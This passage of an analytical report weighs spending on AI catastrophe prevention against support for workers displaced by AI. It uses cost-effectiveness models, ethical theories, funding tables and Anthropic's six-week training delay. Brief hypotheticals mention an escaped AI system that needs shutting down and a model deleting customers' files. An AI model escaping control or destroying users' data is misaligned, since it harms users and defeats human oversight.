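The correction can reverse a practical conclusion. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated, in one of their models, that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would save a year of life for $18 to $50. Thorstad puts the cost at $35,000 to $100,000, assuming a total risk of 20% a century and a programme that lowers biological risk only in this century. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. This is awkward for people who think humanity is in great danger, because the higher they put the risk in every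 century, the less there is to gain from surviving this one.

Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay large. Birth rates are falling in most of the world. If they settle at 1.66 children per woman, as in one projection he cites, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even without a catastrophe.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", when existential risk is high but may fall permanently once humanity becomes wiser, masters its technology and settles other planets. Thorstad mostly sets this hypothesis aside. Christian Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, calls it speculative but thinks it would be overconfident to give it a probability below about 0.1%. If humanity has a one in a thousand chance of reaching Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives, the expected number is still ten trillion. Uncertainty about the number of lives also tends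 to raise the average. Someone who thinks 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> lives are equally likely should expect about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup>, five times the logarithmic midpoint of 10<sup>16</sup>.

Thorstad gives good reasons to distrust anyone who simply multiplies by 10<sup>16</sup>. He does not show that the expected number of future lives is small, because an unlikely but very long future can still account for most of the average. But the case for the large number then depends on that unlikely future. Without it, the comparison still somewhat favours preventing catastrophe, since 20 to 30 billion future people is about three times the number alive today.

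### Small chances of enormous value

Fanaticism, in the technical sense, is the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh any certain good if the stakes are high enough. Tarsney gives an extreme case. We can guarantee hundreds of millions of years of peace and prosperity for all life on Earth, or take a gamble that kills everything immediately unless we beat odds of one in 10<sup>100</sup>. According to fanaticism, some prize would be good enough to make the gamble the right choice. Most people find this very hard to accept. (Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet in return for an unimaginably large reward, draws on the same worry.)

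Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Suppose you can save one life for certain. A 99% chance of saving 100 lives seems better, and a 98% chance of saving 10,000 seems better still. If each step lowers the probability by a hundredth of its value and multiplies the lives by 100, then after 2,000 steps the chance of success is about two in a billion. Anyone who still prefers to save the one life for certain must deny either that every step is an improvement or that a series of improvements leads to a better option. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that consequences like these are worse than accepting fanaticism. Jacob Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that the arguments defeat only the less plausible ways of resisting gambles on tiny probabilities, and that fanatics face some of the same problems. Tarsney takes a middle position, that rational people may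 differ, within limits, in how much weight they give such gambles.

This dispute matters a great deal to a case that depends on a one in a thousand chance of a billion-year future and a tiny change in the risk, but much less to one that puts the risk of extinction at several per cent and counts only people now alive. A government that lowered the risk from 5% to 4% would save 3.4 million American lives on average. Jones's case for spending on safety also left out future generations. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is far above the risks people normally ignore.

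The case of a single donor is less clear, because the risk may be 5% while the donor changes it by only one in a hundred million. Tarsney compares such efforts to slightly shifting an existing probability, which differs from betting on something that almost certainly won't happen. If a million donors each lowered the risk by that much, together they would lower it by one percentage point, but none of them would give if they all followed a rule of ignoring small changes.

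Tarsney also argues that cautious people should often agree with the fanatic in practice. We are very uncertain how much good and bad the world contains regardless of what we do. Given this uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value often has at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every possible level of total value, and it is hard to see why anyone would reject such an option. Tarsney thinks donations to reduce existential risk probably meet this condition, if value adds up across everyone. But his argument does not require people to do everything that might prevent extinction, such as wearing full protective equipment to work in case they are carrying an unknown pathogen that could end humanity.

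### Counting only people who exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who never exist lose nothing, so Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives no longer count, though eight billion deaths still do. Preventing extinction still comes out 34 times ahead in the foundation's case, because that figure counted only people now alive. But it no longer has the overwhelming lead that counting future generations gave it, so the ranking depends much more on the actual probabilities.

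A person-affecting view can also make a high risk of catastrophe look acceptable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone now alive will die of something, and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people have 40 years left on average but would have 400 if superintelligence went well, and would die at once if it went badly. Building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of it going badly is below 90%. Bostrom's models also include safety progress, quality of life and the declining value of extra years, and they suggest that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

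This is an argument against long delays, not against safety research. With 400 years at stake, each percentage point of risk that researchers remove adds four years to everyone's life expectancy. If people had only their normal 40 years to lose, the same reduction would add less than five months. The foundation could therefore accept Bostrom's argument and still fund safety ahead of the workers.

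The calculation also treats an 89% chance that everyone dies exactly like a certainty that 89% of people die. It would approve both, since 11% of 400 years is 44 years. Few people would agree to kill seven billion others so that the survivors could live for centuries. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's describes the person-affecting stance as one possible part of a more complicated ethics, not the view he would endorse overall.

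### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Even if two people would gain the same amount of well-being, a prioritarian would rather help the one who is worse off. This differs from the point that poor people get more out of an extra dollar.

The view seems to favour displaced workers, but it depends on who they are and whom we compare them with. In this illustration, well-being comes in "good years" over a whole lifetime, and the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its good years:

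| Invented case | Good years without the harm | Good years with it | Weighted loss | Weighted loss per good year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable worker loses a career | 80 | 70 | 0.58 | 0.058 |
| Poor worker loses a livelihood | 40 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| Catastrophe kills a 20-year-old | 80 | 20 | 4.47 | 0.075 |

Each good year the poor worker loses counts about 14% more than one the 20-year-old loses, and the comfortable worker's years count least. People who die young are among the worst off because they have had so little life. A prioritarian would therefore worry more about Amodei's possible "underclass" than about graduates who miss careers in finance, and would also give high priority to a pandemic that kills children.

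Weights like these are too small to reverse a large difference. In the foundation's case, a dollar for a displaced worker would have to count 34 times as much as a dollar's worth of safety for the average American, but the square root gives the poor worker's years only about one and a half times the weight of the comfortable worker's. A much steeper formula could close the gap, but it would probably direct the money to the poorest people in the world rather than to American workers. Bostrom also finds that prioritarian weights favour building superintelligence even sooner, presumably because people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain and the least time to wait.

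### Comparing individual complaints

Contractualists object to adding up harms across people. In the best-known version, T. M. Scanlon's, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and we have to compare their objections one by one, because if we added them together, enough mild headaches would outweigh a death.

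Emma Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) applies this to a choice much like the foundation's. A philanthropist can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. In a country of 100 million people, the research would lower the risk of a fatal catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million, which saves 50 lives on average. But each patient can complain of near-certain death, while each citizen can complain only of an extra risk of one in two million. A contractualist who compares these complaints must save the patients.

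Arthur might answer that real people will die if he does not fund the research, even if nobody knows who. This would be a good answer if the danger struck people independently, as many diseases do, because he could then expect about 50 deaths. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone or no one. Curran argues that Arthur therefore faces 100 million possible complaints of death, each of which he must discount almost to nothing.

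Some philosophers allow smaller complaints to add up if they are serious enough compared with the largest one. Curran tests this by asking what people may refuse to do for each other. If a child is choking across the road, you have to help, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death. A tiny risk of death is therefore too weak a complaint to compete with near-certain death, however many people face that risk.

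In the foundation's case, lowering the risk by one in a million is worth about $10 to each American, and each displaced worker would receive $50,000. A contractualist would probably help the workers, even though their total benefit is 34 times smaller.

The same reasoning is also a problem for ordinary disaster planning. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city. The government can either protect the city or treat one dying patient. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives on average, but each resident's complaint is tiny, so contractualism seems to imply that the government should treat the patient. Curran accepts that this is hard to believe, and suggests that governments can justify such projects together, as a programme. A country that prepares for many floods, earthquakes and eruptions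 can be almost sure of saving someone. Curran doubts that this defence works for catastrophic risk projects, because each one changes the odds so little that a country would need an impractical number of them to be almost sure of saving anyone.

Her argument is strong against a small grant with a tiny effect, but may be weaker against a large national policy. If a government could lower the risk of extinction from 5% to 3%, each citizen would have a complaint worth $200,000 if it didn't, which is more than the $150,000 that a displaced worker lost in one of the earlier scenarios. Most people would also think it permissible to refuse to take a 2% risk of death to save a stranger, so by Curran's test these complaints may be serious enough to add together. Whether any policy could have so large an effect is an empirical question.

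Contractualists do not have to put displaced workers first either. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, whose title refers to the Against Malaria Foundation, argues that the theory generally favours helping very poor people alive today over people in the future, even when helping them has lower expected value. A parent whose child may die of malaria has a stronger complaint than an American who has lost an office job. Workers can also have only a weak complaint about being denied a particular policy. For example, a training scheme that raises each worker's chance of avoiding a $150,000 loss by two percentage points has an expected value of only $3,000 per worker.

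### Irreversible harm and unpaid compensation

Another argument for putting catastrophe first is that extinction is irreversible. This argument does not depend on adding up harms across people or on counting future people. A displaced worker can receive money, training or another job, but after extinction nobody would be left to give or receive compensation. A government that underestimates job losses in 2030 can raise benefits in 2032, but one that underestimates the risk of extinction may not be able to correct its mistake. If the two harms seem equally large, this is a reason to work on the irreversible one first.

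The argument is weaker if nobody compensates the losers. Economists often call a change efficient when the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. American unemployment insurance normally replaces about half of a worker's pay, up to a cap, for at most 26 weeks in most states. This comes to about a quarter of a year's earnings. The men in the study of mass layoffs lost between 1.4 and 2.8 years of earnings. Congress often extends benefits in recessions, but it would have to extend them for years to cover a loss of that size.

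We can include this in the calculation by multiplying the loss by the chance that workers are not compensated. Suppose 30 million workers lose a total of $4.5 trillion, and there is a one in five chance that the government compensates them in full. The expected uncompensated loss is $3.6 trillion, and the extinction risk with an equal expected loss falls only from 0.13% to 0.11%. If compensation were certain, most of the financial harm would disappear from the comparison. Anyone who ranks job loss second because workers can be compensated therefore has a reason to support compensating them.

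Money cannot restore the years lost by the Pennsylvania workers who died early, and a 58-year-old who waits seven years for a retraining scheme has probably missed the chance to use it. These losses are permanent for the person, even though society recovers. Lasting mass unemployment could also become hard for society to reverse if it took away citizens' leverage over governments, as Amodei fears. Irreversibility clearly separates extinction from two bad years in the labour market, but not from every kind of economic disruption.

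### Justice and the dignity of work

Some critics think that comparing harms by size, certainty and permanence, as this report has done so far, leaves out justice. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that ethics involves more than arithmetic, and that talk of annihilation makes the displacement of human creative work look trivial. They want AI policy to start with the power of the large technology companies and with whether people alive now can lead minimally good lives. They also think the remedies should come partly from the communities that AI harms.

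The strongest version of this case distinguishes a harm from a wrong. An illustrator who loses customers to a more talented rival is harmed but not wronged. If a company copies her pictures without permission and uses them to build a system that replaces her, she may lose the same income and also have a claim against the company. Such a claim isn't cancelled just because the money could do more good elsewhere. An employer that owes a worker $20,000 in severance pay has no right to give it to pandemic research instead, even if the research would save lives.

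Many people also get things from work that a payment does not replace, such as a sense that others need them, a place in their community and some control over their own lives. A laid-off nurse who received her full salary for life would lose no money, but she might still feel that society had no use for her. Someone who values these things highly will think that the dollar totals understate the harm of job loss and that income support only partly remedies it.

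The argument from dignity has limits. Many people find purpose in retirement, family life or volunteering, and some jobs are degrading. Work may carry so much status partly because most adults currently need it to live. A society with less paid work could perhaps learn to respect people on other grounds, though that might take longer than displaced workers can wait.

Justice does not give us a clear reason to put workers ahead of potential victims of catastrophe either. If a company builds a system that it believes has a 5% chance of killing everyone, it imposes that danger on billions of people who never agreed to it and may get none of the profits. That also seems to be a wrong, and a more serious one than most layoffs. People in poor countries would share the risk but have almost no influence over the companies or governments that create it.

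The argument from justice is strongest when it concerns a particular party's duties. An AI company may owe something to the workers whose output it used, and a government owes its citizens both a basic livelihood and protection from mass death. Neither the company nor the government can excuse neglecting one duty by pointing to another. A foundation that has wronged nobody is freer to spend its money where it does the most good. Even a government need not spend equally on its two duties, because one may cost far more to fulfil.

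## Estimating what extra effort changes

A problem can be enormous and still be a poor use of the next dollar. No amount of money would stop an earthquake from happening, but money spent on strengthening schools in an earthquake zone saves lives because it reduces the damage. The expected harm from any danger is its probability multiplied by its size, and extra effort can lower either:

value of an extra dollar = (size × fall in probability per dollar) + (probability × fall in size per dollar)

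Work on extinction risk has to focus on making extinction less likely, since it can't be made less severe. Labour policy mostly tries to limit the harm from job losses rather than prevent them, because governments are more likely to help displaced workers than to stop firms from using AI.

The effects in this example are all invented. As in the foundation's case, a $100 million grant for safety research lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million, which is worth $3.4 billion. There is also a 50% chance of layoffs that cost 30 million workers a total of $4.5 trillion. Spending $100 million on job placement research would cut that loss by 0.1%, which is worth $2.25 billion on average. Although extinction would be about 750 times worse than the layoffs, the safety grant does only about one and a half times as much good.

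### How the next dollar comes out twenty to one

The usual case for putting the next dollar into catastrophe assumes logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good:

benefit = k × ln(spending), so benefit of the next dollar = k ÷ spending

The constant k covers everything except the budget: how large the problem is, how easily money reduces it, and how much moral weight it gets. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on catastrophe and $20 billion on disruption, and k is the same for both. The next dollar then does 20 times as much good on catastrophe as on disruption. If we give disruption five times the moral weight, the next dollar still does four times as much good on catastrophe. These budgets and weights are illustrative.

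| Weight on disruption, relative to catastrophe | Where the next dollar does more good |
|---|---|
| Equal | Catastrophe, by 20 to 1 |
| 5 times | Catastrophe, by 4 to 1 |
| 20 times | Neither |
| 50 times | Disruption, by 2.5 to 1 |

Equal weights here mean that doubling either budget would do the same amount of good, which does not follow from caring equally about every person.

The same reasoning can count against work on catastrophe. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, suggests that cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the money already invested. He therefore argues that the next dollar could be better spent on making AI go well for animals than on AI safety, although he thinks the animal problem is probably less important. Anyone who puts work on catastrophe ahead of work on jobs because it is neglected also has to take seriously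 fields with even less funding.

### What people actually spend

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is growing very fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, with estimates that are often best guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
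| Ten others | about $97 million | about $400 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had mentioned only about $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", so the true total for 2026 could be well below $1.85 billion. But the table leaves out what governments and AI companies themselves spend on safety.

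The field employs few people for its budget. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022, and that 600 of the 1,100 were technical. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate counts only people at AI safety organisations and misses some university researchers. Benjamin Todd writes in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that thousands of people work full-time on the risks, while more than 100,000 work to bring AI sooner.

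Much less money is aimed specifically at AI and jobs. The largest known commitment is an initial $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which Siddarth and Zaremba announced in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. It will pay for labour-market research, support for workers and communities facing displacement soon, and new ways to share the gains from AI, according to Allwork.Space's *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Arm Pledges $250 Million To Help Workers* (2026). OpenAI itself is funding 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience, as it announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Nobody seems to have counted the people who work on AI-related labour policy.

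These figures reverse the illustration's result. If only money aimed directly at each problem counts, catastrophe gets about seven times as much as disruption, and with equal weights the next dollar does about seven times as much good if spent on disruption. The $20 billion makes sense only if it includes general programmes for unemployed people. American unemployment insurance alone pays out tens of billions of dollars a year.

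How much existing spending to count depends on what the next dollar would buy. A laid-off programmer can claim unemployment benefits whether or not AI caused the layoff, so a grant that tops up those benefits adds to billions of dollars in existing spending. That spending does not pay anyone to work out how a country should support people whose labour nobody needs, so a grant for that work would go to a field where almost no one is working.

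Returns may also diminish at different rates for different kinds of work. The thousandth study of retraining probably adds less than the first, but the thousandth cash payment to an unemployed worker helps about as much as the first if both recipients are equally poor. A logarithmic model therefore suits research and policy design better than income support. It implies that an extra dollar becomes 20 times less useful when spending grows from $1 billion to $20 billion, which may not hold for cash benefits.

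### How the advantage can disappear

If doubling the safety budget does only a twentieth as much good as doubling spending on disruption, the 20-to-1 advantage disappears. This could happen even if the research is good. Dickens points out that research lowers the risk only if companies and governments act on it, and he estimates that putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% as much funding as research. He also thinks researchers are far from solving alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

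Returns to spending may not be logarithmic. If a safety method works only once researchers have solved the whole problem, almost all of the benefit might come from the last billion dollars, with nothing to show for the first few billion. For example, a half-finished method of shutting down an escaped AI system may be useless. In such cases, a small budget is not evidence that the next dollar will achieve much.

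Safety work can also backfire. According to Dickens, people encouraged others to build AI by talking about how important it would be. Anthropic's strategy carries a similar danger. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull its competitors towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to race too. Todd thinks any intervention could easily make things worse, and that anyone confident of helping is wrong.

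A chance of backfiring can greatly reduce a project's expected benefit. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by two in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is only 0.4 in a million, a fifth of what success would achieve. If this were true of safety work in general, its 20 to 1 advantage would fall to 4 to 1, and a fivefold weight on disruption would then put disruption slightly ahead. Labour policy can backfire too. Subsidies that keep people in jobs that will soon disappear, for example, may delay their move to better ones.

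The other danger is that the field cannot absorb the money. The Counterfactual, an AI safety newsletter, argues that research has no room for billions of dollars. It estimates that the whole field has 30 to 60 grantmakers, and reports that three investigators on Coefficient's technical safety team gave out $140 million in a year, or about $47 million each. At that rate, they can hardly examine every project closely.

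The evidence on how well the field can absorb more money is mixed, however. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, says that another of its teams tripled in size, gave out about three times as much, and had about the same impact per dollar. If he is right, returns in that area had hardly begun to diminish. In July 2026, Coefficient announced a single grant of $160 million, and it is offering new organisations potentially $200 million or more as they grow. The grant shows that an organisation can accept that much money, but it is too early to know what the money will achieve.

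Some work on catastrophic risk can use extra money more easily than research can. Todd recommends stockpiles of protective equipment, better air filtration, and monitoring of sewage for new viruses, and a government can buy more equipment without first training more researchers. The Counterfactual proposes spending billions on media and political campaigns. It notes that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the political arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000. But it also reports that the field's biggest film sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States, so a large media budget does not guarantee a large audience.

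The budgets could also change before any extra money arrives. TNW, a technology news site, describes an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide about $37 billion for all causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of how much will reach AI safety, puts the figure at $6.84 billion a year. That figure is fragile because it depends on the value of two companies and on how much their owners choose to give and to which causes.

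Using $6.84 billion instead of $1 billion in the illustration lowers safety's advantage from 20:1 to about 3:1. If disruption gets five times the weight, the next dollar would then do about 1.7 times as much good on disruption as on safety. A donor who expects this money to arrive in 2028 has a reason to give to safety now, while the field is smaller, but no reason to assume the field will still be neglected in five years.

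### Whether others will deal with job loss anyway

Many people already have reasons to prevent job loss or reduce its harm. Displaced workers know that they have lost something, and they vote. Unions bargain over layoffs, and politicians who ignore a factory closure tend to face complaints. Employers have some reason to retrain staff they want to keep. By contrast, nobody can identify the people who will survive because a catastrophe did not happen. Since others are likely to act on job loss anyway, extra effort there may achieve little beyond making them act sooner. If a government would have introduced wage insurance in 2030 anyway, a campaign that gets it passed in 2029 has gained one year of wage insurance.

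Public attention does not guarantee good policy. The policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, finds plenty of general talk about AI and jobs but little work on how to keep displacement from ending in human disempowerment. She cites the policy writer Anton Leicht, who sees few good proposals for dealing with displacement even though politicians are very open to acting on it. Whittlestone suspects that people who worry about extreme risks avoid the subject because they think it is outside their area or already gets enough attention. If she and Leicht are right, a small team that produces a workable plan could have a large effect, because politicians are already open to acting.

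American politicians have cared about unemployment for generations, yet standard unemployment insurance covers only a small part of what workers can lose in a mass layoff. Firms have responded to AI mostly by hiring fewer young people, and the groups that would normally respond to layoffs are poorly placed to notice this harm. A graduate who never got a first job usually has no union and no claim to unemployment insurance, and may not even know that AI was the reason.

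Voters may not help much either, at least until the losses are larger. In the Yale Youth Poll's spring 2026 survey, which The Counterfactual cites, 24% of voters picked AI as an important issue, while 84% picked the cost of living. This suggests that they will care about lost income, but they may not connect it to AI or support policies designed for it.

The same test applies to catastrophe, since others will do some of that work anyway. A company has commercial reasons to stop its model from deleting customers' files, and a government that fears biological attack will pay for some defences without prompting from donors. The best opportunities for donors are the parts of each problem that nobody profits or wins votes by solving.

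### Correcting mistakes after the harm appears

Because extinction is irreversible, the two harms differ in when effort is useful. If AI displaces accountants in 2029, governments can see which accountants found new jobs, learn which schemes helped them, and spend more on those. Waiting does some harm, but it also brings information, so money may do more good if it is spent later, when the problem is better understood. People can lose control of sufficiently powerful AI only once, as Todd says, so effort to prevent that is useful only before it happens.

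Early work on catastrophe has an advantage over early work on economic disruption, even if the two harms are equally large and equally easy to reduce. Acting early helps only with harm that later action could not prevent or repair. Suppose, with invented figures, that layoffs will cost workers $100 billion a year until the government responds, and that it will respond fully after two years. Preparing in advance can save at most $200 billion, even if the losses would have reached $3 trillion over thirty years without a response. Nobody can respond after extinction, so preparing in advance can prevent the entire loss.

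The argument from correction does not cover all catastrophic risk. If a cyberattack or an engineered virus killed a million people, the survivors could still change the law before the next one. Safety laws can also be corrected as long as the catastrophe has not happened, so Dickens worries little about imperfect legislation. He notes that the first environmental protections were weak and that later ones strengthened them. In a brief review of past cases, he found that weak regulation led to strong regulation more often than not. The argument therefore supports starting early on AI takeover, but not waiting for a perfect law.

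It also fails for job loss that comes faster than governments can act. Suppose AI will displace 30 million workers at a steady rate, and a legislature needs three years to agree on a response. If the displacement takes 20 years, 4.5 million people lose their jobs before help arrives. If it takes four years, 22.5 million do. The legislature is equally slow in both cases, but in the second one it misses three quarters of the people it meant to help. (These numbers are invented too.)

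Fast displacement of workers is a real possibility. Amodei describes political institutions as very slow, while observing that AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. Some of the harm, such as early deaths, would also be irreversible.

A government can prepare without knowing how severe job displacement will be. It can pass a law now that extends benefits automatically when long-term unemployment reaches a certain level, and pay almost nothing if that never happens. Preparing this way costs much less than supporting 30 million people in advance, so the risk of fast displacement is a stronger argument for designing policy early than for spending large sums early.

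### One person's chance of making a difference

Critics sometimes call AI safety a form of Pascal's mugging, and a common reply is that the risk of an AI catastrophe is not tiny. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows that this reply fails because the relevant probability is the chance that your own action averts the disaster. In his example, God will toss a coin to send everyone to heaven or to hell, and a stranger in a dark alley offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should keep your wallet because the stranger almost certainly can't fix the toss.

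That chance can be small and still worth taking seriously. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 1,100 people in McAleese's count together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The average worker then has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of making the difference. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely take precautions or buy insurance against one-in-a-million risks. By that standard, the chance of making a difference through a career in safety is not too small to act on. But a new recruit would probably add less than the average, and if the whole field lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, the average worker's chance would be 1 in 110 million.

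A small donor's chance is lower still. If $1.85 billion a year buys the same one-point reduction, a $1,000 donation has about a 1 in 185 million chance of preventing extinction. Even so, it would save 1.8 American lives on average, without counting anyone abroad or in the future. If safety spending is a thousand times less effective, saving a life costs about $540,000, much less than the $10 million the government will pay but much more than the best global health charities need. The donor should therefore worry less about the tiny probability than about whether the assumed effect is realistic.

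Thornley thinks the chance of preventing a disaster is high enough to justify working on AI safety. Policy is still unsettled, and he thinks most people are only about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. But a person who can influence events can also make them worse, so the chance of causing a disaster must be subtracted from the chance of preventing one.

Helping displaced workers is less of an all-or-nothing gamble. An economist has only a small chance of changing national policy, but a local retraining programme can help a few hundred people whether or not anything else changes. People who dislike long odds have a reason to prefer that kind of work, even if its expected value is lower.

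### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model shows how much effort and effect can differ. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, reports that the group's model implies the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

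The main reason is that research continues while the training run is paused. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments. What its researchers learn from them can make up for some of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The group expects much more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

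| Measure | Median delay in the group's model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

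Two weeks of waiting therefore achieve more than six weeks of delayed training, probably because the waiting period applies again to each new model. The comparison assumes that Anthropic keeps the waiting period throughout the takeoff, when AI is rapidly improving AI, but the company has so far adopted it only as an experiment. Lifland's estimates for the longer waiting period also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All the estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

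Days of delay are also an incomplete measure, because Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve security and alignment. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. This work might lower the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later, but nobody has estimated by how much.

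If, hypothetically, an extra year of preparation would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, a delay of two and a half days would lower it by about 0.007 points. At $10 million per American life, that is still worth about $230 billion, so a very small effect can justify an expensive measure when the harm is large enough. But someone who assumed that the six weeks of effort produced six weeks of delay would put the value at $3.9 trillion, about 17 times too high, which is enough to cancel most of a 20-to-1 advantage.

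## Weighting scenarios by how far effort can alter them

How much a grant for safety research helps depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, AI companies will probably manage it without the grant. If it is impossible, the grant changes nothing. The grant matters most if the companies might fail but more research could make them succeed. People who reason this way give more weight to scenarios where effort could change the outcome, even when they think other scenarios are more likely.

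MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* explains the idea through an invented conversation. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the piece in 2017.) Amber, an investor, asks a security expert called Coral to advise a start-up whose founder does not take security seriously. Coral thinks that tactful advice could improve the odds fivefold, from 1,000,000 to 1 against success to 200,000 to 1 against. But the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. Coral thinks it would make much more sense to help a project that started at 15%. Applying the same fivefold improvement to other starting points shows why:

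| Chance of success before | Chance after the odds improve fivefold | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

For small improvements there is a simple formula, where p is the chance of success and the log odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p):

gain in chance of success ≈ p × (1 − p) × gain in log odds

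The product p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore changes p about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. This assumes that a given amount of work always multiplies the odds by the same factor, which is convenient but may not be true.

The p in the formula has to be the chance of success within one scenario, because a middling overall estimate of risk doesn't show that effort can do much. For example, someone might put the chance of AI takeover at 50% because they think alignment is either trivial or impossible and can't tell which, and extra effort would achieve nothing in either case.

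### Playing to your outs

Players of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* call the same reasoning "playing to your outs". An out is a card or event that a losing player needs in order to win. Wizards of the Coast (2015), the game's publisher, illustrates the idea with a professional match in which Craig Jones was far behind Olivier Ruel. Jones drew a card that could damage either Ruel's best creature or Ruel directly. Removing the creature would only have postponed defeat, although it looked sensible, so Jones used the card on Ruel. He then drew the card that dealt the last three points of damage.

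In a case like this, a player gives up nothing by planning to draw the card they need, because without it they lose however they play. If the card comes, they will probably win if they prepared for it and probably lose if they played normally.

A player with more than one out also has to consider how likely each one is. Suppose there are 40 cards left in the deck, including four copies of one winning card and one copy of another. The chance of drawing the first is 10% and the second 2.5%, so a player who can prepare for only one should normally choose the first.

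Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, applies the rule to AI for people who think humanity is losing badly. A card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways to avoid an AI catastrophe. Playing to your outs might therefore mean spending most of your time looking for them, such as new alignment methods or policies that would allow more time. Ladish warns against relying entirely on one clever scheme, but he thinks it is reasonable to work on something that has to go right for any plan to succeed, even if the rest of the plan will probably fail.

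### Conditioning and weighting

There are two ways to act on this reasoning. Conditioning on a scenario means planning as if it were certain to happen. Impact weighting keeps all the scenarios in view and plans by probability times leverage. This invented example uses three scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability | Leverage: points of success added by a unit of effort | Probability × leverage | Share of impact |
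|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: success is nearly certain | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 14% |
| Contested: it could go either way | 30% | 1 | 0.30 | 83% |
| Hopeless: failure is nearly certain | 20% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3% |
| All three | 100% | | 0.36 | 100% |

The contested scenario has less than a third of the probability but accounts for 83% of the impact, so it should get most of the attention. Conditioning and weighting both lead to that conclusion, but they give different estimates of how much the effort achieves. Someone who conditions on the contested scenario will credit each unit of effort with a full point, although its expected effect is only 0.36 points.

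The difference can change which of the two kinds of harm a donor chooses to address. Suppose the same money could instead help displaced workers, and the donor values this help as much as half a point of success against catastrophe. Safety work is the better use of the money under conditioning, where it is worth 1 point, but helping the workers is better under weighting, where safety work is worth 0.36.

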